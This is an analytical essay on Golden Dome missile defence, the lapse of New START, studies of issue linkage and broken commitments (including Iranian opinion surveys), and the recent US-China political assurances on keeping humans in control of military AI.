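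Suppose a missile burns for three minutes, and the defence needs one minute to detect it and fire. An interceptor moving at 6 kilometres a second can travel 720 kilometres in the remaining two minutes. A circle with that radius covers about 1.6 million square kilometres, or 1/313 of the Earth's surface. The United States would therefore need about 313 interceptors in orbit to have one, on average, within reach of any given launch site. To fire two at each of ten missiles launched together, it would need 20 within reach, or about 6,300 in orbit.

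This rough estimate ignores the interceptors' altitude. Designers might halve the number by choosing orbits that pass more often over Russia and China. A delay of 90 seconds instead of 60 would raise the estimate to about 11,000.

An eleventh missile in the same salvo would require another 630 interceptors, so Russia or China could overwhelm such a system fairly cheaply. But the same interceptors would do much better against missiles launched a few at a time, because fresh ones would keep arriving overhead. Damaged forces might retaliate that way after a first strike, firing their remaining missiles over several hours. Golden Dome therefore gives Moscow better grounds for its old complaint about a first strike than ten interceptors in Poland did.

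### Cost and schedule

In May 2025 Trump said that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, before he left office. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

The larger number in that title comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs. In May 2026 it estimated the cost of building and running such a system for 20 years. Buying the system would cost just over $1 trillion, and space-based interceptors make up more than half of the total (DefenseScoop, 2026). The CBO assumed four layers, with several thousand satellites, about half a dozen sites for stopping intercontinental missiles and 35 regional sites against cruise and hypersonic missiles. It judged that even this system would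 let some missiles through if Russia or China attacked with a large part of its arsenal (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The two estimates may be for different designs. The CBO called its design "one illustrative approach", according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), and did not claim to cost the administration's plan. Guetlein has attacked the CBO's estimate and says he will stay within $185 billion, but outsiders cannot check this because his office has published little about the design. The office first briefed the CBO five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, according to Novelly's *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (2026). At the hearing, Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, concluded from the various estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected. If $185 billion is a real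 ceiling, the administration will most likely build far fewer space-based interceptors than the CBO assumed.

Congress has so far paid for the programme through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. Reconciliation provided $24.4 billion in 2025, and the administration asked for another $17.5 billion in 2026, nearly all of it by the same route. By August, Guetlein was warning Congress that there would be no Golden Dome unless it made the money a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). Senate appropriators later cut the $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to Giltner's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*.

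On 23 November the White House asked for $5 billion in a stopgap spending bill. It warned that production already under way could not otherwise continue (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Existing funding runs out on 11 December.

Nobody has yet put a working interceptor of this kind in orbit. In April 2026 the Space Force hired 12 companies to develop prototypes, with $3.2 billion shared between them, according to Mint's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX out of key Golden Dome contest*. At the start of December Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped five companies from parts of the contest after the first tests. SpaceX lost its place in the control software work but can still compete to build the interceptors. The first demonstrations should come in 2028, according to El Español's *El Pentágono deja a SpaceX fuera del software que controlará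 los satélites* (2026). Trump leaves office in January 2029, so his successor will probably decide whether to build the space-based layer. Guetlein has said he would abandon the interceptors in orbit if they cost too much, and Democrats who doubt both the cost and the need will control Congress from January 2027, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*.

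### Putin's offer to keep New START's limits

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It also allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits. For the treaty's last three years, Russian compliance in effect rested on that political assurance. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors had previously checked by examining missiles they chose themselves.

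Without any limits, Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by adding warheads to existing missiles, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate that TRT World reported in 2025. A 60% increase would bring the arsenal from 1,550 warheads to about 2,480. The United States could do something similar because its missiles have many empty places for warheads.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired, provided that the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the existing balance of deterrence. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so under his proposal each would keep to the limits without being legally bound to. He told his officials to watch American missile defence closely, especially any preparation to put interceptors in space.

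Trump told reporters in October that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. In January 2026 he said that if the treaty expired, it expired, and "We'll just do a better agreement." It lapsed on 5 February. Trump wrote that day that American experts should work on a new, modernised treaty instead of extending a badly negotiated one that Russia was violating. Six days later Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told the Duma that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. Russia had ended a similar moratorium on intermediate-range missiles six months earlier.

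Washington had some reasons to refuse, mainly that New START did not cover China. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, argue that the expected growth of China's arsenal to 1,500 warheads by 2035 makes bilateral treaties inadequate. Putin's offer also included no inspections, and its second condition was loose enough for him to end the arrangement whenever he liked.

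These reasons count more against a long treaty than against a one-year pause. China has a little over 600 warheads, so growth to 1,500 by 2035 means about 100 a year. The United States would have risked falling behind by roughly that many, and it could have used the year to prepare extra warheads without deploying them. The condition on missile defence would have barely constrained the United States, since no interceptor will reach orbit for a demonstration before 2028. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* recommended accepting the year and using it to restore some verification. An offer without inspections is easy to make, so asking Putin to add them would have tested whether he was serious.

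The brief also notes that Americans who oppose new agreements point to Russian and Chinese violations. Other sceptics doubt that Moscow and Beijing would trust an American commitment again after Washington left both the INF Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran.

### Beijing in May, Shenzhen in November

In a joint statement issued in Beijing on 20 May 2026, Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping called Golden Dome "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and said the plan contradicted the principle that offensive and defensive weapons are connected. The United States had accepted a version of that principle in New START's preamble. Putin and Xi also regretted that Washington had let the treaty expire and criticised unnamed nuclear powers that planned to place shorter-range missiles close to other countries. Russia released film the same day of its troops taking nuclear warheads to Iskander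 launchers during an exercise in Russia and Belarus, according to The Straits Times' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*.

Russia supported China's refusal to join nuclear talks between Moscow and Washington. That support matters more for bargaining than the complaints do, because the Trump administration wants China in any new agreement.

The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. They talked for 80 minutes and published a short "declaration toward peace". The declaration repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and says their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no numbers, dates or inspections.

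Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls it "woefully insufficient". He notes that the three countries, together with Britain and France, had signed a stronger text in 2022, which at least mentioned disarmament as a goal. All five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010, but the talks have not led to any arms control. Kimball wants them to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START.

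Without inspectors, a freeze would be easier to check for missiles than for the warheads on them.

The next day Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who had dismissed the American cancellation of 2013, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. In Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), he said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, but that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre los riesgos nucleares*, he wanted any agreement to cover "all the factors" that affect strategic stability, including new military technologies. Golden Dome is plainly one of those factors. In June 2025 he had told the Russian news agency TASS that such programmes created obstacles to arms control that would be hard to overcome.

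Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, had sounded more eager three days before Ryabkov spoke. He said that arms control needed urgent discussion, first between Moscow and Washington, according to *Песков заявил о необходимости срочного диалога России и США по вооружениям* (Тимошинов, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because Russia wants talks with Washington as long as they cover missile defence and do not have to include China.

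### What each side would demand

For *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, Averre (2026) interviewed people who had worked on the old treaties for the two sides. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who headed the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, called New START "the ideal". He thinks nuclear agreements should be between equals and that China is still far behind. He said that if Trump wants to include China, then Britain, France, India and Pakistan should join too. But he also sees a problem with a wider treaty, because Russia would not accept British inspectors throughout its arsenal in return for inspecting Britain's handful of submarines.

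Buzhinsky also objects that each country is deterring a different set of countries. Russia worries about the United States, Britain and France, while China worries about the United States and India, so a single ceiling would make little sense to most of them. China says that joining would be neither fair nor realistic while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own, which means it would wait until they shrink or its own catches up.

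Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, expects Russia and China to raise Golden Dome in any future talks. Before the leaders met, she suggested that they agree on a broad framework committing them to disarmament talks, without ceilings or a timetable. She thought even that would be progress, because China has been so reluctant even to discuss nuclear limits. The Shenzhen declaration fell somewhat short of this, since it promises talks about risks, not disarmament.

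### Can the United States trade Golden Dome away?

The argument for offering to limit Golden Dome is that Washington would be giving up something it mostly does not have. In 1972 the Soviet Union froze its offensive missiles partly to limit defences that the United States might build later, and Russia and China are at least as worried now. Giltner, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks that giving up Golden Dome could be a symbolic step toward a compromise. He also points out that a weapon is much easier to stop before it exists. Interceptors in orbit do not yet have soldiers who operate them or towns that depend on their bases.

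But a government that offers to limit a weapon in return for concessions has to persuade the other side that it would otherwise deploy it. Safeguard had survived two years of Senate votes when Moscow agreed to make concessions in return for limits on it. Golden Dome faces a sceptical Senate, an incoming Democratic majority and a programme chief who talks openly about dropping its most threatening part, all of which Moscow and Beijing can follow in the press.

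The United States also faces a difficulty that Nixon did not, because it would now be bargaining with two countries. A limit on Golden Dome would protect Russian and Chinese missiles equally, whichever country made a concession in return. Suppose, in arbitrary units again, that the United States loses 4 from the limit and Russia and China gain 3 each. Suppose also that each of them can make a concession from which it loses 2 and Washington gains 3.

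| What happens | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both make concessions | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Only Russia does | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Only China does | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Golden Dome fails by itself | −4 | +3 | +3 |

The United States should accept only the first deal. Russia and China would each prefer the other to make the concessions, and would most like Congress to cancel the programme without concessions from either. Cancellation on those terms is worth 3 to China and a deal is worth 1, so China does better by waiting if it thinks the chance of cancellation is more than one in three. The same is true of Russia. The numbers are invented, but they show why doubts in Congress hurt the bargain even if both countries badly want the limit. They also suggest that Russia has less reason than it seems to bring China into the talks, since China's absence gives Moscow an excuse not to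 make concessions.

The programme's aim also makes a compromise harder. Clinton could offer to stay at 100 interceptors because he only wanted to stop a few North Korean missiles. If the aim is to defend against Russia and China, Washington cannot accept a limit that leaves the system useless against them, and Moscow and Beijing would make no concessions in return for any other limit. To reach a deal, Trump would first have to change the aim of a project he has promised to complete. Reagan refused a similar trade over SDI.

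A partial trade looks more promising. The United States could keep its ground-based interceptors for use against North Korea and agree not to test or deploy any in orbit for perhaps ten years, in return for Russian limits on warheads. Tests in space are fairly easy to observe. Deployment would be harder to check, because Russia can count satellites with radars and telescopes but cannot easily tell an armed one from a sensor or a communications relay, and the United States already has thousands in orbit. Russia would probably want to inspect some new satellites before launch, and American companies and intelligence agencies would object.

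Both countries could also easily reverse their parts of such a deal. Russia could put warheads back on its missiles within months or a few years, while the United States would need much longer to deploy large numbers of interceptors. Russia would therefore have less reason to fear a reversal than the United States would, at least at first, and the agreement might last longer than its wording would suggest. But if Congress cancels the interceptors before negotiations begin, the United States will get nothing in return, just as it got nothing for closing the last Safeguard site in 1976.

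## What studies find about linkage and broken commitments

Nobody can rerun the six disputes without the link or the broken promise to see what would have changed. Researchers have looked for patterns in larger sets of negotiations, in experiments and in opinion surveys. They have mostly asked whether adding a second issue helps governments reach a deal, and whether a government that breaks its word suffers for it later.

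### Trade offers in alliance talks

The most direct test of linkage comes from military alliances rather than arms control. *Does Issue Linkage Work* (Poast, 2012) examines failed negotiations as well as successful ones, because a researcher who looks only at treaties cannot tell whether an offer made agreement more likely. Failed talks may leave only a few letters in an archive, so the political scientist Paul Poast searched diplomatic histories for them and added them to a database of alliances. His list for 1815 to 1945 has 308 negotiations involving at least one European power, of which 181 succeeded and 127, or 41%, failed.

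He looked for offers of trade or aid, because governments usually negotiate those separately from alliances. In May 1877, for example, Lord Beaconsfield, the British prime minister, asked Austria-Hungary how much money it wanted for an alliance against Russia, but he did not get the alliance.

Poast then matched negotiations that included a trade offer with negotiations that did not, based on features such as army size and the number of states involved. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have left out some failed offers, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After accounting for this, Poast estimated that the effect was at most 23 percentage points.

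These figures rest on very few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. When Poast applied the same method to negotiations from 1815 to 1859, the result reversed, and a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. He advised great caution about that number, but he had a reason to expect a difference. A second issue can help only if the other side wants what is offered, and European governments did not much value free trade before Britain and France signed their 1860 trade treaty.

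Two older objections also apply. James Morrow argued that an extra offer can look like weakness and encourage the other side to hold out for more. George Downs and his colleagues suspected that governments add issues mainly to agreements they were going to reach anyway. Matching negotiations by army size cannot rule this out, because army size does not measure how much the leaders wanted a deal.

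Poast also tested whether linked agreements last. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility* (Poast 2013) examined buffer states, which lie between two rivals, as Poland did between the world wars. They are a hard case because allies are reluctant to defend a country so likely to be invaded. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that buffer states with trade provisions in their alliances were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states. Their allies were also less likely to break the terms opportunistically.

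It is unclear how far these findings apply to arms control. Allies mostly want each other to be strong, while each party to an arms treaty would gain if only the other disarmed. An ally can also cut off trade quickly after a breach, whereas a country that has scrapped its missiles may need years to replace them. According to reviewers for the scholarly forum ISSF, Poast's later book on alliances stresses other causes of success, namely whether the parties' war plans are compatible and whether they have attractive alternatives to a deal. Alternatives clearly mattered for the ABM Treaty, which Bush was able to leave.

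### Do governments remember broken promises?

Some political scientists doubt that governments use another government's record to judge whether it will keep its word.

Jonathan Mercer studied crises over Morocco and Bosnia before the First World War for *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they like to its circumstances. When a rival backs down, its opponents are pleased, so they attribute this to circumstances rather than to weakness. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), examined German judgements of Britain and France in the 1930s, and the later crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders asked whether an opponent had the power to carry out a threat and enough at stake to do so, and paid little attention to what the opponent had done before.

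Their critics think the historical record understates the effect. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, point out that officials seldom write down what their colleagues already know. An opponent's past behaviour may also shape officials' beliefs about its interests, in which case a memo that mentions only interests partly reflects that behaviour. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* describes growing agreement among scholars that reputations exist, but a review in RJISSF's *Roundtable 14-12* calls the debate unresolved.

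Mercer and Press were also studying resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a crisis. A government can have plenty of resolve and still be a bad treaty partner. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, therefore studied what happened to states after they had an opportunity to honour an alliance commitment. He found that their record of honouring commitments affected both their later alliances and their involvement in disputes. But *International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios* notes that states keep forming alliances with unreliable partners.

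In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz studied three centuries of government borrowing and found that defaults damaged borrowers' reputations. Lenders charged unfamiliar borrowers more and improved the terms as those borrowers built up a record of repayment. An unexpected default did more damage than one in hard times, when lenders already expected trouble. Debt suits this kind of research because interest rates provide a measure of lenders' trust. Arms control has no comparable measure, and a state may treat its creditors much better than its treaty partners.

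Circumstances matter in alliances too. LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue in *How International Reputation Matters* that a past violation is informative only if it helps to separate reliable states from unreliable ones. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that its partner is reliable, and the partner then leaves an agreement. If 20% of reliable states and 60% of unreliable ones would have left in that situation, the estimate should fall to 44%. If the situation was so bad that 80% of reliable states and 90% of unreliable ones would have left, it should fall only to 67%. This gives a departing government a reason to say that circumstances forced it out, and the other side a reason to deny it.

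The harm may go beyond lost agreements. Blandford, a lawyer, argues that violating security commitments has historically led rivals to arm, form hostile alliances and refuse informal cooperation. This harm is hard to measure because governments choose which promises to break. Suppose a government belongs to ten agreements, and leaving them would do it 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of harm. If it gains 3.5 units from leaving any one of them, it will leave the three that are least harmful to leave. A researcher who studies those three will find an average harm of 2 units, although the average for all ten is 5.5. The results may be correct for the promises governments broke but show little about how harmful it would have been to break the others.

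Selection also makes promises look safer than they are. Earlier work by Ashley Leeds and others found that allies failed to meet their obligations about 25% of the time. Poast suspects the rate is this low partly because governments are selective about their partners, since so many alliance negotiations fail.

### Leader, state or issue

If a government breaks a promise, other countries may hold it against the leader who broke it, against the country as a whole, or only in dealings on that issue. Which of these they do matters a great deal to a new president who inherits the last one's record.

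In August 2014, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested this on 1,804 Americans recruited online. Participants read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had backed down in earlier disputes, whether the same leader had been in charge, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. They then asked how likely A was to back down this time.

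Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 35% if it had backed down before and 80% if it had not. The record mattered whichever country was stronger, which fits poorly with Press's argument. When the leader had complete control over foreign policy, a record of standing firm raised the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 if there was a new one, so more than half of the effect remained after a change of leader. A change of leader reduced the effect less when the leader had very little control.

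A second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed scenario of a crisis between the United States and Iran. A record of standing firm raised participants' estimate of the chance that Iran would stand firm in the crisis from 32% to 66%. The effect of that record was 11 percentage points larger if Iran still had the same leader and that leader was influential, and 5 points larger if the same leader was not influential.

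These experiments are limited because they tested online participants rather than foreign ministers, and the scenario gave participants the record directly. The question was again about resolve, so the results show that people can attach a record to both a leader and a country, but not how they would judge a broken treaty. Renshon and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the effects than on their size.

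If the same logic applies to promises, other countries should blame a president who acts alone more than they blame the United States. But the ability to act alone comes with the office, so a partner could forgive the United States for one president's decision and still worry that the next president would do the same.

*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, a theoretical study, describes how blaming the leader could support cooperation. Other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated while that leader stays in office, which gives citizens a reason to choose someone else. This works only if voters care enough about the lost cooperation. Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, lost the 2020 election and won the 2024 election, and the agreement probably decided neither result.

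How often a new government changes course also matters. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. They identified new leaders who depended on different groups in society from their predecessors, since those leaders should have more reason to change policy. Such changes in leadership were associated with ending alliances early in non-democracies, but had no effect in democracies.

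*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the argument to other kinds of policy, covering alliances, United Nations votes, economic sanctions and trade from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as consistent as non-democracies in everything but trade. Michaela Mattes, discussing the study in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023), offers two reasons. Democratic leaders need broad support, so successive leaders depend on many of the same voters. Legislatures, courts and officials can also slow a leader who wants to change course.

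This seems to conflict with the American record in arms control. Bush left the ABM Treaty, Obama cancelled the Polish and Czech sites, and Trump left the Iran agreement, each after the presidency had changed parties. But these examples were selected because a president reversed a commitment, so they cannot show how often new presidents do so. Agreements with rivals also have less support at home than alliances do. Congress voted overwhelmingly to support NATO when Trump criticised it, according to Mattes, whereas many Republican senators wanted the ABM Treaty to end. Mattes also warns that political polarisation could make democracies less consistent, especially if each new government sets out to undo what the last one did.

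### Iranian opinion and the American withdrawal

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) had been surveying Iranians since 2014, so it has results from before and after the withdrawal.

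Iranians' support for the 2015 nuclear agreement fell from 76% in August 2015 to 51% in December 2018, according to Good Authority's *Would Iranians welcome a new nuclear deal*. It then changed little. In 2021, 48% were in favour and 47% against, according to The Iran Primer's *Poll*. Support was 47% in March 2024.

The withdrawal explains only part of the fall. The first two surveys are more than three years apart, and many Iranians were disappointed with the agreement before Trump left it. In a June 2017 survey of 1,004 people, 63% thought the agreement had not yet improved the economy as they had hoped, according to Davison and Lobe in *Iranian Public May Be Turning More Skeptical, Hostile Toward US*.

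Respondents also considered a question closer to measuring trust, which was whether the agreement had shown that "it is not worthwhile for Iran to make concessions" because other powers might not keep their side. (The American Conservative's *The Nuclear Deal and Iranian Public Opinion* gives the full wording.) In January 2018, four months before the withdrawal, 67% agreed. In December, CISSM found that 72% did. With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance could easily produce a change of up to four points, so the five-point rise is only just larger than that. Two-thirds of Iranians already held the view that one might expect the withdrawal to produce, possibly because Trump had been threatening to leave and sanctions relief had disappointed them.

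The withdrawal may have done more damage to trust in the countries that stayed in the agreement. By October 2019, most Iranians lacked confidence that Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China would keep their obligations, the first time the surveys had found a majority with that view, according to *Iranian Public Opinion under 'Maximum Pressure'* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2019). Those countries had not given Iran the economic benefits it expected. Distrust may also have spread to another issue, since by December 2018 a growing majority, 58%, opposed any limits on Iran's missiles.

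The agreement's Iranian supporters also lost popularity. In August 2015, 61% of Iranians had a very favourable view of President Hassan Rouhani, whose government negotiated it. By early 2021 the figure was 7.6% (Responsible Statecraft, 2021). A poor economy would have hurt him anyway, but other leaders could reasonably see his decline as a warning about signing an agreement that the United States might leave.

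A new American president did not restore Iranians' confidence. CISSM's *As Biden Weighs Renewed Diplomacy, Slim Majority in Iran Support Deal* reports that Iranians welcomed Joe Biden's arrival but had become less willing to make concessions that might go unreturned. *Iranian Public Opinion in the Early Days of the Pezeshkian Administration* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) reports how respondents rated the candidates' likely policies toward Iran before the 2024 election. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median was 0 for Trump and 4 for Kamala Harris. This resembles the experiments in that the leader mattered, but even Harris scored below the midpoint.

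Despite their distrust, most Iranians surveyed in 2021 wanted to stay in the nuclear deal. Maryland Today's *Only Half of Iranians Expect Restored Nuclear Deal, UMD Survey Finds* reports on a survey of 1,001 people soon after Ebrahim Raisi became president. If Washington gave no reliable assurances, 28% wanted Iran to withdraw formally, 36% wanted it to stay in while meeting only some obligations, and 31% wanted a gradual return to full compliance.

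Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, after Iran had been negotiating with the Trump administration. Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025), in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, surveyed 1,000 Iranians that September and October. About three-quarters believed Trump had used the talks to buy time for the attack. Half said Iran should not resume negotiations until it was confident that Washington wanted a mutually beneficial deal, and roughly another 30% wanted credible assurances against further attacks. Yet a majority thought temporary limits like those in the 2015 nuclear deal could be acceptable. More than 70% thought any deal must proceed step by step, with Iran getting a benefit for each concession.

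Some Iranians may not tell a telephone interviewer what they think. Only a third of those surveyed in October 2024 believed that people in Iran felt comfortable voicing political opinions. The researchers usually call landlines, and only about half of the people selected take part. When they added mobile phones in 2023, they found only two significant differences between landline and mobile respondents. Nearly 80% of respondents opposed the government's limits on social networks, which makes it less likely that they are simply repeating the official line, but they may be more careful about nuclear policy.

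The larger difficulty is that Iran's voters do not decide its nuclear policy. The government still wanted relief from sanctions, so it kept negotiating with Washington in 2021 and 2025 despite the public's distrust, roughly as Press would predict. The surveys suggest that the broken promise mattered more for the terms of a new deal than for whether Iran would talk. Iranians wanted assurances, smaller steps and quicker benefits.

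### Winning trust back

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how a distrusted state might provide such assurance. In his account, a state is trustworthy if it prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states will both promise to cooperate, so a rival can't tell them apart by their promises. To reassure its rival, a trustworthy state has to make a sacrifice that an untrustworthy one would be unwilling to make.

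Suppose a trustworthy state would gain 5 from a lasting agreement, while an untrustworthy one would gain 6 by persuading its rival to lower its guard and then exploiting it.

| Step | Cost if trustworthy | Cost if untrustworthy | Who takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap some old tanks | 1 | 2 | Both |
| Withdraw the forces needed for a surprise attack | 4 | 8 | Only the trustworthy state |
| Disband most of the army | 7 | 14 | Neither |

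The untrustworthy state loses more from each step because it had planned to use the forces. Only the second step helps show whether a state is trustworthy. A state that wants to be believed has to go further than is comfortable, but not so far that it would be worse off even if the agreement succeeded.

Kydd's main example is Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for NATO to do the same. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been foolish to do this. But the Soviet Union was also short of money, and an untrustworthy government might have made some of the cuts for that reason. If a rival thinks a trustworthy government would make such cuts 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20%, then seeing the cuts should raise its estimate that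 the government is trustworthy from, say, 40% to about 73%. That may be enough for the rival to sign an agreement, though probably not one without inspections.

Kydd's theory fits the United States less well, because a sacrifice by one president reveals little about what the next will do. Biden could have shown that he intended to keep the Iran agreement, but Iranians would still have had to guess who would win in 2024. Senate approval would have been better evidence, since it requires support from two-thirds of the senators voting. Even so, the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved. Iran would have had more reason to value a benefit that no later president could take back, such as money already paid. A step-by-step agreement gives similar protection, because Iran would still be holding back some of its concessions if the United States left halfway through.

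## What the United States and China have promised each other on AI

The United States and China have no treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI). Since November 2024 their presidents have given each other a few political assurances about it, most only a sentence or two long. The two governments' accounts of these assurances only partly overlap.

| Meeting | In both accounts | In the American account only |
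|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Care in developing military AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Official talks on AI | A "protocol" to keep AI models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and more talks in November | Use of the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI, in some form | Human involvement in military decisions |

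### Lima: a sentence about nuclear weapons

In Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The sentence does not mention AI, but it comes in a paragraph about AI. The Chinese version, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Commerce, uses almost the same words but omits the next sentence of the American readout, in which both leaders favoured developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner".

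In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the agreement a basic principle to build on and said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He distinguished it from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would carry out the agreement.

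This promise required little sacrifice from either government, since neither leader has an obvious reason to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it may have been a real change for China, which, according to another reporter, had refused to sign a similar text in Seoul a few months earlier. Sullivan would not say what had changed.

### Talks and an incident channel

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that the two countries would also "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only the dialogue. Quartz (2026)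 cites a July Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in a first round of talks in September.

The presidents met again in Washington in late September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. China's statement also mentioned the channel and the dialogue, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

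Such a channel could help in an emergency, and each side would quickly notice if the other stopped answering. But it does not limit what either country builds or uses. The published summaries do not define an incident or require either government to report one.

The next round of the dialogue was due by November. The Korea Times wrote that this probably meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Reports from Shenzhen do not describe a separate round of talks between officials or indicate whether the incident channel is working yet.

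### Shenzhen, as Bessent described it

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they also issued a declaration on nuclear risks with Vladimir Putin. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions he gave of the agreement: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

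These are different promises. Patriot batteries and Aegis ships can already fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person may be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid this, while the other two would probably allow it. The third applies only to starting an operation, so software could take over once a general had approved the attack. All three are weaker than the Lima statement, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

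According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This account is broader than Bessent's and does not mention military decisions. Washington had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared just after the meeting.

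All the specifics about military AI therefore come from Bessent. He attended the meeting, so he should know what the leaders said. But he was choosing his words in a live interview and presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

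### Why human control is hard to see

Washington cannot use satellites to check whether a Chinese drone squadron is following the rule that Bessent described. Satellite images can show how many drones and control vehicles the squadron has, but the equipment and the attack look the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

Radio signals provide limited evidence of whether a person or software is controlling a drone. A remotely piloted drone needs a link to its operator, so a drone that picks out and attacks a target despite heavy jamming is probably controlled by software. But the link can stay open even when software makes every decision, and a crew could change the settings between flights.

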